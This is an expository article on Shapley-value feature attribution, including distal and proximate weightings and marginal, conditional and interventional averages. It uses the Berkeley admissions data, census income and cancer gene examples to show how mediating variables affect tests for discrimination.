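# Proximate and distal attribution of predictions as a test for discrimination through mediating variables

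## How a sensitive attribute reaches a prediction through other variables

Feature attribution explains a prediction made by a statistical or machine-learning model, such as an applicant's estimated chance of admission to a university. It divides the prediction among the model's input features, giving each a positive or negative share. One use of feature attribution is to look for discrimination. Sensitive attributes are characteristics, such as sex and race, on which decisions should not unfairly depend. If one of them receives a share of a prediction, the model may be discriminating.

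A sensitive attribute often influences other variables, such as department choice, income or neighbourhood, which in turn influence the prediction. These variables are called mediators. Suppose a model predicts lower chances of admission for women than for men because women apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. Whether the model appears to discriminate can depend on the attribution method. For the same model and applicants, one method may assign part of the difference to sex, while another may assign all of it to department choice.

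### The Berkeley admissions case

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for the fall of 1973. The university admitted about 44 percent of the 8,442 men and about 35 percent of the 4,321 women who submitted complete applications. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) calculated that if both sexes had had equal chances, the university would have admitted 277 more women. Chance alone could not plausibly produce so large a shortfall.

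At Berkeley, individual departments largely decided whom to admit, so the three researchers looked for the departments responsible for the overall deficit of 277 women. They set aside 16 of the 101 departments, which had either no women applicants or no rejections. Among the remaining 85, they found four with a statistically significant bias against women, which together accounted for a deficit of only 26 women. Six departments had a significant bias in the other direction, with a deficit of 64 men. Bias in individual departments therefore did not seem to explain the overall deficit of women.

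The explanation was that, across the campus, departments that attracted many women tended to be harder to get into. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but 2 percent of the applicants to mechanical engineering. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the pooled figures disappears or reverses within the individual groups. The six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications, are enough to show it. The figures below come from a textbook treatment by Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*.

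| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments but a lower rate overall. Just over half of the men applied to departments A or B, compared with 7 percent of the women, and those departments admitted most of their applicants. To remove the effect of this difference, Freedman and colleagues averaged the departmental rates for each sex, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, men and women combined. The weighted averages were 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women.

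Bickel and colleagues made a similar correction for the whole campus. They multiplied each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who had applied there and added up the results. This gave an expected total of about 1,433 women. The university had admitted 1,493, or 60 more, a difference that would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. They concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole and that the cause lay earlier, in schooling. Women were "shunted by their socialization and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields. Mathematics was one reason, since departments that required more of it were on average easier to enter, and fewer women had the preparation.

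This reading assumes that the men and women who applied to a given discipline were equally well qualified, an assumption the researchers stated but did not test. If the few women who applied to engineering were stronger candidates than the men, equal admission rates there would be a sign of discrimination. Bickel and colleagues also pointed out that an aggregate measure can be near zero because one department's bias against women cancels another's bias against men. They concluded only that the admissions process did not seem to be the place to look for prejudice against women, not that women had met none.

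### The gap and the causes of the gap

The Berkeley study distinguished "bias" from "discrimination", two words that people often use interchangeably. It defined bias as an association between sex and the decision that was too strong to put down to chance, and discrimination as the influence of an applicant's sex on the decision when sex was immaterial to the applicant's qualifications. Counting decisions is enough to check for bias in this sense, but discrimination is a claim about causes, and the same gap can have quite different causes.

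A causal graph is a way to write such claims down. It is a diagram in which each variable is a point and arrows run from causes to their direct effects, without ever forming a loop. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, draw the Berkeley case with three variables and three arrows: from sex to department choice, from department choice to admission, and from sex straight to admission. A directed path is a route through the graph that follows the arrows. Here there are two directed paths from sex to admission,

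$$\text{sex} \rightarrow \text{admission} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{sex} \rightarrow \text{department} \rightarrow \text{admission},$$

and department choice is the mediator on the longer one. When Bickel and colleagues compared men and women within each department, they were trying to shut off the longer path and see whether anything still came through the direct arrow.

Whether that comparison succeeds depends on which other variables belong in the graph. A common cause is a variable with arrows to two others. For instance, an applicant's state of residence might affect both the choice of department and the committee's decision, which would make the two correlated even if neither influenced the other. A common effect is a variable with arrows from two others. If good test scores and personal referrals both help an applicant get in, admission is their common effect, and admitted students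 with poor scores will have had referrals more often than those with good scores. Selecting people by a common effect creates an association between its causes, even if they are unrelated in the whole population.

When these two structures are combined, the Berkeley comparison can mislead. The statistician William Kruskal raised this point in an exchange with Bickel, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) works out its consequences. If residence affects department choice, then department choice is a common effect of sex and residence, and men and women within one department may differ in where they come from. Suppose women apply to English wherever they live, men apply mostly if they live in California, and the committee prefers Californians and ignores sex. Men will then be admitted to English at a higher rate than women, although nobody has discriminated.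 If the committee instead marks men down, the two influences could offset each other and produce equal rates. Department-specific skills could have the same effect as residence, and the Berkeley records contain neither.

Bhadane and colleagues looked for a test that would survive a hidden common cause of this kind. Suppose that sex has no direct influence on the decision, and that the hidden cause is equally distributed among men and women. Each applicant would then get the same answer from a given department as a man or as a woman. The share of either sex that applies to the department and gets in cannot exceed the share of all applicants whom the department would admit if everyone applied, and the same holds for refusals. Since those two shares of all applicants add up to one, every department $d$ must satisfy

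$$\max_{s} P(d, \text{admitted} \mid s) + \max_{s} P(d, \text{refused} \mid s) \le 1,$$

where $s$ stands for the applicant's sex. A violation would count as evidence of a direct influence. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the data for the six largest departments, drew a million samples from it, and found no violation in any of them. They describe the question of fairness at Berkeley as "undecidable" from these data, because graphs with and without the direct arrow can both account for the figures.

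That verdict seems right, but passing the test is even weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds. The left-hand side cannot exceed the share of men who applied to the department plus the share of women who did. In the table above, that sum is largest for department C, at about 0.44. With applicants spread out this way, the inequality would have held even if all six departments had refused every woman.

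Kilbertus and colleagues point out that different causal graphs can produce exactly the same data. To identify the causes of an admissions gap, an analyst therefore has to make assumptions about which arrows the graph contains, based on knowledge of how admissions work.

### Dividing one prediction among its features

Committees made Berkeley's decisions, but a model trained on such records could reproduce the gap, and the same question would then arise about each of its predictions. Attribution starts with the difference between the model's prediction for one applicant and its average prediction over all applicants. If the average chance of admission is 42 percent and this applicant's is 33 percent, the method divides the 9-point difference among the applicant's features.

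The most common rule for the division goes back to Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for sharing out what a team of players earns together. Shapley-based scores are still among the most studied attribution schemes, according to *Beyond Shapley* (2026). The features take the part of the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and for any subset $S$ let $v(S)$ be the model's average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. With no features known, $v(\emptyset)$ is the overall average, and with all of them known, $v(N)$ is the prediction itself. Now reveal the features one at a time and record how much the prediction moves at each step. The size of a feature's step usually depends on what came before it, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order. In the notation of Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, feature $i$ receives

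$$\phi_v(i) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \frac{1}{n!}\Big[\, v(\{j : \pi(j) \le \pi(i)\}) - v(\{j : \pi(j) < \pi(i)\}) \,\Big].$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of all $n!$ orders, and $\pi(j) < \pi(i)$ means that feature $j$ comes before feature $i$ in the order $\pi$. The bracket is the average prediction just after feature $i$ becomes known minus the average prediction just before.

The appeal of the formula is that it is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

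- Efficiency: $\sum_{i \in N} \phi_v(i) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The shares add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the average, with nothing left over.
- Linearity: $\phi_{a u + b w} = a\,\phi_u + b\,\phi_w$, where $u$ and $w$ are two functions of the same kind as $v$, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers. If a model is a weighted mix of two others, its attributions are the same mix of theirs.
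- Nullity: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ that does not contain $i$, then $\phi_v(i) = 0$. A feature that never moves the average prediction gets nothing.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_v(i) = \phi_v(j)$. Two features that are always equally informative get equal shares.

(The number four is partly a matter of packaging. In the version in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* there are three axioms, and efficiency has a wording that also covers players who contribute nothing.)

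Bickel and colleagues made up a university to explain their paradox. It has two departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare". Machismatics receives applications from 400 men and 200 women and admits half of each sex. Social warfare receives applications from 150 men and 450 women and admits a third of each. Suppose a model predicts each applicant's chance of admission from the department alone, giving one half for machismatics and one third for social warfare. Its average prediction is 41.7 percent for all applicants and 38.5 percent for women.

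A woman who applies to social warfare has a prediction of 33.3 percent, 8.3 points below the average. If we reveal her sex first, the average moves from 41.7 to 38.5, so sex gets −3.2 points and department gets the remaining −5.1. If we reveal her department first, department gets the entire −8.3, because her sex adds nothing once the department is known. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives −1.6 points to sex and −6.7 to department.

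Sex therefore receives part of the attribution even though the model does not use it as an input. This does not violate the nullity axiom, which applies to the averages $v(S)$ and not to the model's formula. Learning that an applicant is a woman makes it likelier that she applied to social warfare, which changes the average. The calculation fills in the unknown department from applicants of the same sex, and other ways of filling it in give different attributions. The −1.6 is hard to interpret as a measure of discrimination because it combines an order in which sex matters with one in which it does not.

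Frye and colleagues propose using the causal graph to choose among orders instead of averaging over all of them, which gives what they call asymmetric Shapley values. Distal attribution reveals causes before their effects, so a root cause such as sex is credited with any influence it has through mediators. Proximate attribution reveals effects before their causes, so the mediators are credited with that influence and sex only with the remainder. For the woman above, the distal share of sex is −3.2 points and the proximate share is zero. Both figures are correct, and choosing between them requires judging which influences are acceptable. Interpreting the zero as a sign that the model is fair requires already accepting department choice as a legitimate route from sex to admission, or what Kilbertus and colleagues call a resolving variable. Someone who believes that the university kept social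 warfare short of places because women wanted to study it would not accept that, and would want to see the −3.2.

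## Dividing credit by the order in which features are revealed

The Shapley value gives every order of revealing the features the same weight, $1/n!$. Frye and colleagues let the analyst choose the weights instead. Write $w(\pi)$ for the weight of order $\pi$, where no weight is negative and all of them add up to one. The asymmetric Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_v^{(w)}(i) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} w(\pi)\Big[\, v(\{j : \pi(j) \le \pi(i)\}) - v(\{j : \pi(j) < \pi(i)\}) \,\Big].$$

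The bracket is the same as in the ordinary formula, and setting every weight to $1/n!$ brings back the ordinary Shapley value.

Most choices of weights have nothing to do with causes, but the distal and proximate weightings do. Call feature $i$ an ancestor of feature $j$, and $j$ a descendant of $i$, if a directed path leads from $i$ to $j$. The distal weighting is

$$w_{\text{distal}}(\pi) \propto \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(i) < \pi(j) \text{ whenever } i \text{ is a known ancestor of } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

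where the sign $\propto$ means that the weights still have to be scaled to add up to one. The proximate weighting turns the inequality around, so that known descendants come before their ancestors. Either way, all the permitted orders count equally.

A data set may have hundreds of features, and an analyst may be sure of only a few causal relations among them, for instance that age influences education and not the reverse. Each known relation rules out some orders, and the average is taken over the rest. Knowing the whole causal graph may leave only one order. If no causal relations are known, either weighting gives the ordinary Shapley value.

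### An admissions example with two models

Suppose a university has two departments and half of its applicants are men. Of the men, 80 percent apply to department 1 and 20 percent to department 2. Among the women it is the other way round, so each department receives half of all applications. The causal graph of the features has one arrow, from sex to department. Let $D$ be 1 for an applicant to department 1 and 0 for an applicant to department 2, and let $M$ be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Two models predict an applicant's chance of admission:

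$$f_1 = 0.2 + 0.4\,D, \qquad\qquad f_2 = 0.2 + 0.4\,D + 0.1\,M.$$

Model 1 ignores sex. Model 2 adds 0.1 for every man, whichever department he chooses.

To divide the prediction for a man who applied to department 1, we need the average prediction when neither feature is known, when only one is known, and when both are known. The figures below are conditional averages, taken over applicants who share the known features. Marginal and interventional averages can give different results.

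| What is known | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| He is a man | 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52 | 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.62 |
| He chose department 1 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.60 | 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.68 |
| Both | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.60 | 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.70 |

The 0.8 in the third row of model 2 is the share of men among applicants to department 1, because 50 percent of all applicants chose that department and 40 percent of all applicants are men who chose it.

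The credit to divide for Model 1 is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The distal weighting reveals sex first, which moves the average from 0.40 to 0.52, and then department, which moves it to 0.60, so sex gets 0.12 and department gets 0.08. The proximate weighting reveals department first, which moves the average from 0.40 to 0.60. Revealing his sex afterwards changes nothing, so department gets 0.20 and sex gets zero. The credit to divide for Model 2 is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. With sex first, sex gets 0.62 − 0.45 = 0.17 and department gets 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08. With department first, department gets 0.68 − 0.45 = 0.23 and sex gets 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02. Equal weighting takes the mean of each feature's credit across the two orders.

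| Weighting | Model 1: sex | Model 1: department | Model 2: sex | Model 2: department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distal | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Proximate | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Equal | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.095 | 0.155 |

Only the proximate weighting gives sex no credit in model 1 and some credit in model 2. Model 2 gives every man an extra 0.1, but the proximate weighting credits only 0.02 of that to sex. Because department 1 is mostly men, its average prediction already includes the other 0.08, which the proximate weighting credits to the department.

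The same thing happens in any model of the form $a + bD + cM$. Writing $E$ for an average over applicants, the share of sex is

$$\text{distal: } c\,(M - E[M]) + b\,(E[D \mid M] - E[D]), \qquad \text{proximate: } c\,(M - E[M \mid D]).$$

For the man in department 1 under model 2, the distal share is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.17 and the proximate share is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The proximate share is zero whenever $c$ is zero, however strongly the model relies on department. When $c$ is not zero, the size of the proximate share also depends on how surprising the applicant's sex is, given the department. A woman in department 1 has a proximate share of 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.08, four times the size of the man's under the same model.

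### Giving up the symmetry axiom

Efficiency, linearity and nullity hold within every order, so they also hold in any weighted average of orders. Symmetry is the only axiom that some choices of weights violate.

Suppose that every man applied to department 1 and every woman to department 2, and that Model 1 still predicted 0.60 for the man and 0.40 on average. Revealing either feature would now raise the average to 0.60, because each one determines the other. Symmetry would require crediting 0.10 to sex and 0.10 to department, even though the analyst knows that sex influenced the choice of department. Frye and colleagues argue that when one feature fully determines another, an analyst may prefer to give the cause all the credit. This is a good argument against requiring an even split, but it doesn't favour the cause over the effect, since someone who wants to know which feature the model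 uses could just as reasonably give the whole 0.20 to department.

Game theorists dropped symmetry long before anyone applied the idea to predictions, and they call the resulting divisions random-order values or quasivalues. *Value theory without symmetry* (2000) describes a related construction in which players enter a game at random times between 0 and 1, and each receives the average amount they add to the group already present. If all players draw their times from the same distribution, every order is equally likely and the result is the Shapley value. If sex always enters in the first half of the interval and department in the second, the result is the distal weighting.

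Frye and colleagues credit Monderer and Samet's *Variations on the shapley value* (2002) with first relaxing symmetry, but that chapter surveys earlier work. In *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (1999), Khmelnitskaya traces random-order values to a 1988 paper by Robert Weber.

In Khmelnitskaya's account, Weber's result replaces symmetry with a further condition called monotonicity, which requires that no feature receive a negative share if learning more features never lowers the average. Frye and colleagues leave this condition out when they say that asymmetric Shapley values are the only divisions that satisfy efficiency, linearity and nullity. Without it, the weights only have to add up to one, and some can be negative. In model 1, for example, give the order with sex first a weight of 2 and the order with department first a weight of −1. Sex then gets 2 × 0.12 − 0 = 0.24,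 and department gets 2 × 0.08 − 0.20 = −0.04. The shares add up to 0.20, and linearity and nullity hold too. Yet department, the only feature model 1 uses, has a negative share for a man who gained from his choice. Frye and colleagues' definition excludes such cases because it allows only weights between zero and one, so the omission affects their claim of uniqueness but not the method.

Restricting the orders can also make the calculation easier. *Beyond Shapley* considers a causal graph whose only arrows run from one root feature to every other feature. For such data, computing ordinary Shapley values is intractable even when the model uses a single feature. But distal shares are quick to compute for simple models such as decision trees, because the root always comes first and the remaining features are independent of one another once it is known.

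For other graphs, the same researchers propose drawing permitted orders at random. At each step the program picks a feature whose causes have all appeared already, and it is more likely to pick one that leaves many ways to complete the order. Counting those ways is hard for some graphs, so the program may have to approximate. The researchers also warn against taking the causal graph from a statistical model without further thought, because the model's arrows can describe the correlations accurately and still get the direction of causation wrong.

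### Sex in the census income data

Frye and colleagues tried the distal weighting on the Census Income records from the machine-learning repository at the University of California, Irvine. They trained a neural network to predict from 12 features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 76 percent of the people fall in one of the two income classes, and the network classified 84.7 percent of the test cases correctly.

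To get shares for the model as a whole, the researchers took the probability that the network had assigned to each person's true income class, divided credit for it among the features, and averaged the shares over everyone. These global shares add up to the model's accuracy above a baseline. Accuracy here means how often one would be right by drawing each person's answer at random with the model's probabilities. The baseline is how often one would be right by drawing it with the probabilities predicted for another person picked at random.

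Suppose the university in the admissions example admits applicants at the rates model 1 predicts. The baseline accuracy is then 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. Using the model's actual predictions raises it to 0.60, so there is a gain of 0.08 to divide between sex and department. The distal weighting gives about 0.029 to sex and 0.051 to department, while the proximate weighting gives all 0.08 to department.

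For the census model, Frye and colleagues first computed ordinary Shapley values. With marginal averages, marital status mattered much more than relationship, which is the person's position in the household. With conditional averages, the two mattered equally because they are so closely correlated that either one nearly determines the other. The researchers then put age, sex, native country and race first, in any order among themselves, followed by the other eight features in any order. That leaves 4! × 8! = 967,680 of the 479 million possible orders.

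Sex had a fairly small share under equal weighting, but under the distal weighting it had the largest share of all 12 features, about 3 percent of accuracy. This is larger than it seems, because guessing at random in the proportions 76 to 24 would be right about 64 percent of the time, and only the accuracy above that is divided among the features.

The jump occurs because the distal weighting always puts sex before the features it helps to predict, which Frye and colleagues list as marital status, relationship, occupation and weekly working hours. Sex therefore gets the credit for everything it predicts about them. If all orders are equally likely, sex comes before all four in only one order out of five. In the others, at least part of the information sex could provide has already been revealed. For example, if the value of relationship is "husband", learning the person's sex afterwards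 adds nothing.

This does not make the 3 percent a measure of discrimination, because it includes the effects of whatever leads men and women into different jobs and working hours, and of one household category having a person's sex in its name. The figure would be much the same for a network that never used sex directly, if it used the other features in the same way.

Another experiment by Frye and colleagues shows how strongly the order alone can affect the division of credit. They trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each divided into 178 time steps, and revealed the steps in chronological order. The steps' shares of the credit fell by a factor of about a hundred after the first 25 steps. Yet each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of continuous activity, so no part of it is systematically more informative than another. The early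 steps got the credit because they were revealed first and the later steps mostly repeated the same information.

The shares did have a precise meaning, however. When the researchers trained separate networks on only the beginning of the recordings, the networks' accuracy closely matched the running total of the shares. A distal share therefore measures how much a feature contributes before its descendants are known. Those descendants may still carry almost all of the same information.

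### Genes, tumours and the choice of direction

Medical researchers have a practical reason to prefer the distal weighting. They often judge the value of genetic data by adding them to a model that already contains clinical variables, and the improvement is often disappointing. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) argues that this procedure underrates the genes. Genes influence how far a disease has progressed, so a model that includes the stage of a tumour already has part of the information the genes could provide.

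They tested the idea on 845 patients with colorectal cancer, 253 of whom had a relapse or another event that ended their relapse-free survival. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 676 patients and tested it on the other 169. The measure of performance was the C-index, which is roughly the share of patient pairs whose outcomes the model puts in the right order, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The full model scored 0.754, and a model refitted without the genetic data scored 0.731. By this comparison, the genetic data would add only 0.023.

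Shapley values that weighted all orders equally gave the genes 0.130 of the 0.254 above chance and disease state 0.091. When van de Wiel and colleagues required genes to come before disease state, the genes' share rose to 0.173 and that of disease state fell to 0.062. The genes therefore look like the most important part of the model when they enter before disease state, but almost worthless under the usual procedure of adding them last, which resembles a proximate share.

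Features whose place in the graph is uncertain can enter the order at any point. The researchers treated age, gender and tumour site this way because these may be correlated with both genes and disease state, and they did not want to assume a direction. With genes $G$, disease state $D$ and one such feature $C$, the permitted orders are $GDC$, $GCD$ and $CGD$, each with a weight of one third.

For a simple linear model, van de Wiel and colleagues worked out the shares exactly. Let $G$ now be a single genetic variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Disease state is $D = \gamma G$ plus independent noise, scaled so that it also has variance 1, and the model predicts $\beta_1 G + \beta_2 D$. The distal shares are

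$$\phi(G) = (\beta_1 + \beta_2\gamma)\,G, \qquad\qquad \phi(D) = \beta_2\,(D - \gamma G).$$

The genetic variable gets credit for its own term in the model and for its influence through disease state. Disease state gets credit only for the part that the gene does not predict. If disease state is revealed first, the gene's credit is $\beta_1(G - \gamma D)$, which has the same form as the proximate share of sex in the admissions example.

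In this linear case, the distal share equals the total effect that a standard mediation analysis would find. But the researchers warn against interpreting such shares as causal without further assumptions. A causal estimate for their cancer data would depend on why age and the other uncertain features are correlated with the genes and the disease, which the researchers did not know.

Frye and colleagues prefer the distal weighting because they want to know how much genes matter in total. Other questions require the proximate weighting, and they use a variant of it in an admissions experiment on discrimination.

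Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, go further and treat the direction as a matter of convention. Their example is a chain $X \rightarrow M \rightarrow Y$, in which a signal $X$ affects an outcome $Y$ through a mediator $M$, with noise added at each step. All three variables average 0.5, and all three equal 1 in the case they examine. The best prediction of $Y$ is the value of $M$, which is 1, so the credit to divide is the 0.5 by which the prediction exceeds the average.

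The ordinary Shapley value gives each cause 0.25. Urbaniak and colleagues object that this hides the difference between a cause that acts on the outcome directly and one that acts only through something else. They require the nearer cause to score higher, but they call this "a convention rather than a law of responsibility". They think a method that scored the more distant cause higher would be equally principled.

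Asymmetric Shapley values distinguish the two causes. The distal weighting gives 0.5 to $X$ and 0 to $M$, and the proximate weighting does the reverse. But Urbaniak and colleagues also want every genuine cause to receive some credit, and here each weighting gives one cause none. Their own measure, which simulates the outcome both when a variable keeps its value and when it changes, gives 0.283 to $M$ and 0.249 to $X$.

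Neither direction seems more correct than the other in a chain like this one. In other graphs, though, one direction is wrong because it assigns credit that corresponds to no causal influence.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise glucose and are unrelated to each other. In the paper's numerical version, 15 percent of patients have diabetes. Given a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 18 percent. If we then learn that the patient ate 110 units of carbohydrate, against an average of 60, the probability drops to almost zero, because breakfast explains the reading.

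Revealing glucose first therefore gives a large breakfast a strongly negative share, as if it protected against diabetes. The ordinary Shapley value averages the two orders, which halves this negative share. The proximate weighting would make the problem worse here, because it always reveals glucose before breakfast. The distal weighting would reveal breakfast first and give it a share of exactly zero, since breakfast alone does not help predict diabetes. Martin and Haufe prefer a different remedy, which treats the other features as set from outside rather than merely observed.

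## Three ways to average over features that are not revealed

Martin and Haufe's remedy changes the averages $v(S)$ rather than the order in which features are revealed. Any attribution needs these averages, because a model cannot make a prediction with part of its input missing. If an analyst has revealed only an applicant's sex, the model still needs a department, so the analyst has to average its predictions for both departments and decide how much weight each one gets.

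Write $x_S$ for the applicant's values of the revealed features, and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unrevealed features, which vary from person to person. The three usual choices are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{marginal:}\quad & v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],\\
\text{conditional:}\quad & v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big],\\
\text{interventional:}\quad & v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big].
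\end{aligned}$$

The marginal average draws the unrevealed features from the whole population and ignores the revealed ones. The conditional average draws them from people who share the revealed values. The interventional average draws them from the population as it would be if someone had set the revealed features to those values. It is written with the *do* notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A feature that has been set is no longer influenced by its causes, but it still influences its effects. Setting everyone's sex to male would therefore change which departments people choose, while assigning everyone to department 1 would not change their sex.

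The marginal average shows what the model computes when one entry in its input changes and the others do not. The conditional average shows how much a feature helps predict the model's output, including through everything correlated with it. The interventional average shows what would happen to the output if the feature itself changed and its effects changed with it. All three give the same result when the features are unrelated to one another.

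The names often cause confusion. Many writers call the marginal average "interventional", for a reason explained below, and some call the version with the *do* operator "causal".

### The man in department 1 again

Model 2 predicts $0.2 + 0.4D + 0.1M$, which gives 0.70 for the man who applied to department 1, compared with an average of 0.45. The three methods differ only in the intermediate steps from 0.45 to 0.70.

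| What is known | Marginal | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| He is a man | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| He chose department 1 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The marginal average in the second row is still computed as if half of the applicants chose department 1, although 80 percent of men do. Subtracting the rows in each order gives the shares.

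| Average | Distal: sex | Distal: department | Proximate: sex | Proximate: department | Equal: sex | Equal: department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Conditional | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.095 | 0.155 |
| Interventional | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

With marginal averages, the order makes no difference here because Model 2 adds up its terms. The order could matter in a model where the effect of sex varied by department.

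The proximate share of sex rises from 0.02 to 0.05 when the analyst sets the department instead of observing it. Observing department 1 is evidence that the applicant is a man, so the conditional average already includes 0.08 of the 0.1 bonus, leaving 0.02 for his sex to add. Setting the department gives no evidence about sex, just as if the university had assigned people to departments by lottery. Half of the people in department 1 would then be men, so the average would include 0.05 of the bonus and revealing his sex would add the other 0.05.

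A woman in the same department has a proximate share of −0.05 with interventional averages and −0.08 with conditional ones. The difference between her share and the man's is 0.10 either way, which equals the bonus. The choice of average changes the zero point, which depends on the department's own mix of men and women only when the averages are conditional.

In this example, interventional shares match conditional shares in the distal order and marginal shares in the proximate order. The same is true of larger causal graphs, as long as the graph is fully known and no hidden cause affects several features. A distal order reveals causes first, and under those assumptions observing a cause is equivalent to setting it. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) notes this equivalence for known graphs. A proximate order reveals effects first. Setting an effect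 does not change its causes, so the unrevealed features keep their population distribution. The choice between conditional and interventional averages therefore matters most in the proximate order.

### Explaining the algorithm or the world

The best-known software for Shapley values is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. They defined the values with conditional averages, but these are hard to compute, so the software approximated them with marginal averages. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the values should have been defined with marginal averages in the first place. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

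The simplest example from Janzing and colleagues has two features that are each 0 or 1 and always equal, and a model that returns the first and ignores the second. When both features are 1, the ordinary Shapley value with conditional averages gives the second feature a share of 0.25. With marginal averages, the second feature gets zero, which Janzing and colleagues consider the only acceptable answer for a feature the model does not use.

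Their general argument distinguishes a person's features from the entries in the model's input. The entries cause the output but not one another. If an engineer changes "woman" to "man" in a data file, the applicant's department stays the same. The marginal average gives the effect of this kind of intervention, which is why it is called "interventional". Computing it requires no knowledge of causes outside the computer.

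Janzing and colleagues also tested the two averages on linear models, including some trained on smartphone motion data. They defined a feature's correct share as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, and the marginal version came much closer to this than the other did. This is weak evidence, because for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value. Someone who thinks a feature deserves credit for what it predicts about the others would not accept the formula as the correct answer.

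The main objection to marginal averages is that they can require predictions for people who could not exist. Frye and colleagues point out that, in the census data, the calculation may combine "never married" with "husband". The model saw no such people in training, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland favour conditional averages in risk management for this reason, as marginal averages can give highly correlated features implausibly large shares. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) raises the same concern. Yet the analysts in that study found a variant that draws every unrevealed feature separately the clearest of all, even though it produces more impossible combinations.

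Frye and colleagues reply to Janzing and colleagues that the two groups are explaining different things. Janzing and colleagues describe a process that runs from features to inputs to output, and ordinary Shapley values are enough for that. Asymmetric Shapley values are meant to reflect causes in the data as well. The reply seems fair, and it doesn't refute the argument about the algorithm. But people who ask about discrimination often care about more than the algorithm. If women are less likely to get in because the model favours a department that few women choose, the effect on them is real, although changing the "sex" entry would not reveal it.

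Conditional averages are a poor guide to such effects too. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, give the example of a model that predicts an employee's salary from age, education and seniority. Suppose that only education is known. The marginal average ignores the fact that education helps people reach senior positions. The conditional average takes account of this, but it also shifts the employee's likely age, as though a degree could make someone older. The interventional average changes seniority and leaves age alone. For their causal graph it works out as

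$$E[Y \mid do(e)] = E_A\big[\,E[Y \mid e, A]\,\big],$$

where $Y$ is salary, $e$ the level of education and $A$ age. In words, take the average salary of people with that education at each age, and then average over the ages in the whole population.

Parafita and colleagues apply the method to outcomes as well as to models. At a university, that would mean explaining the committees' decisions instead of the predictions of a model trained on them. The method requires a full causal graph and the answer to a separate causal question for every subset of the features. They answer all of these questions with a single simulation model trained on the data, but its estimates depend on the graph being correct.

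### Shares under four causal structures

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, apply interventional averages to a model's predictions. They also split each step into a direct and an indirect part. Let $S$ be the features revealed before feature $i$ and $R$ the features still unrevealed after it. The step for feature $i$ is then

$$\underbrace{E[f(x_{S \cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_S)] - v(S)}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{v(S \cup i) - E[f(x_{S \cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_S)]}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

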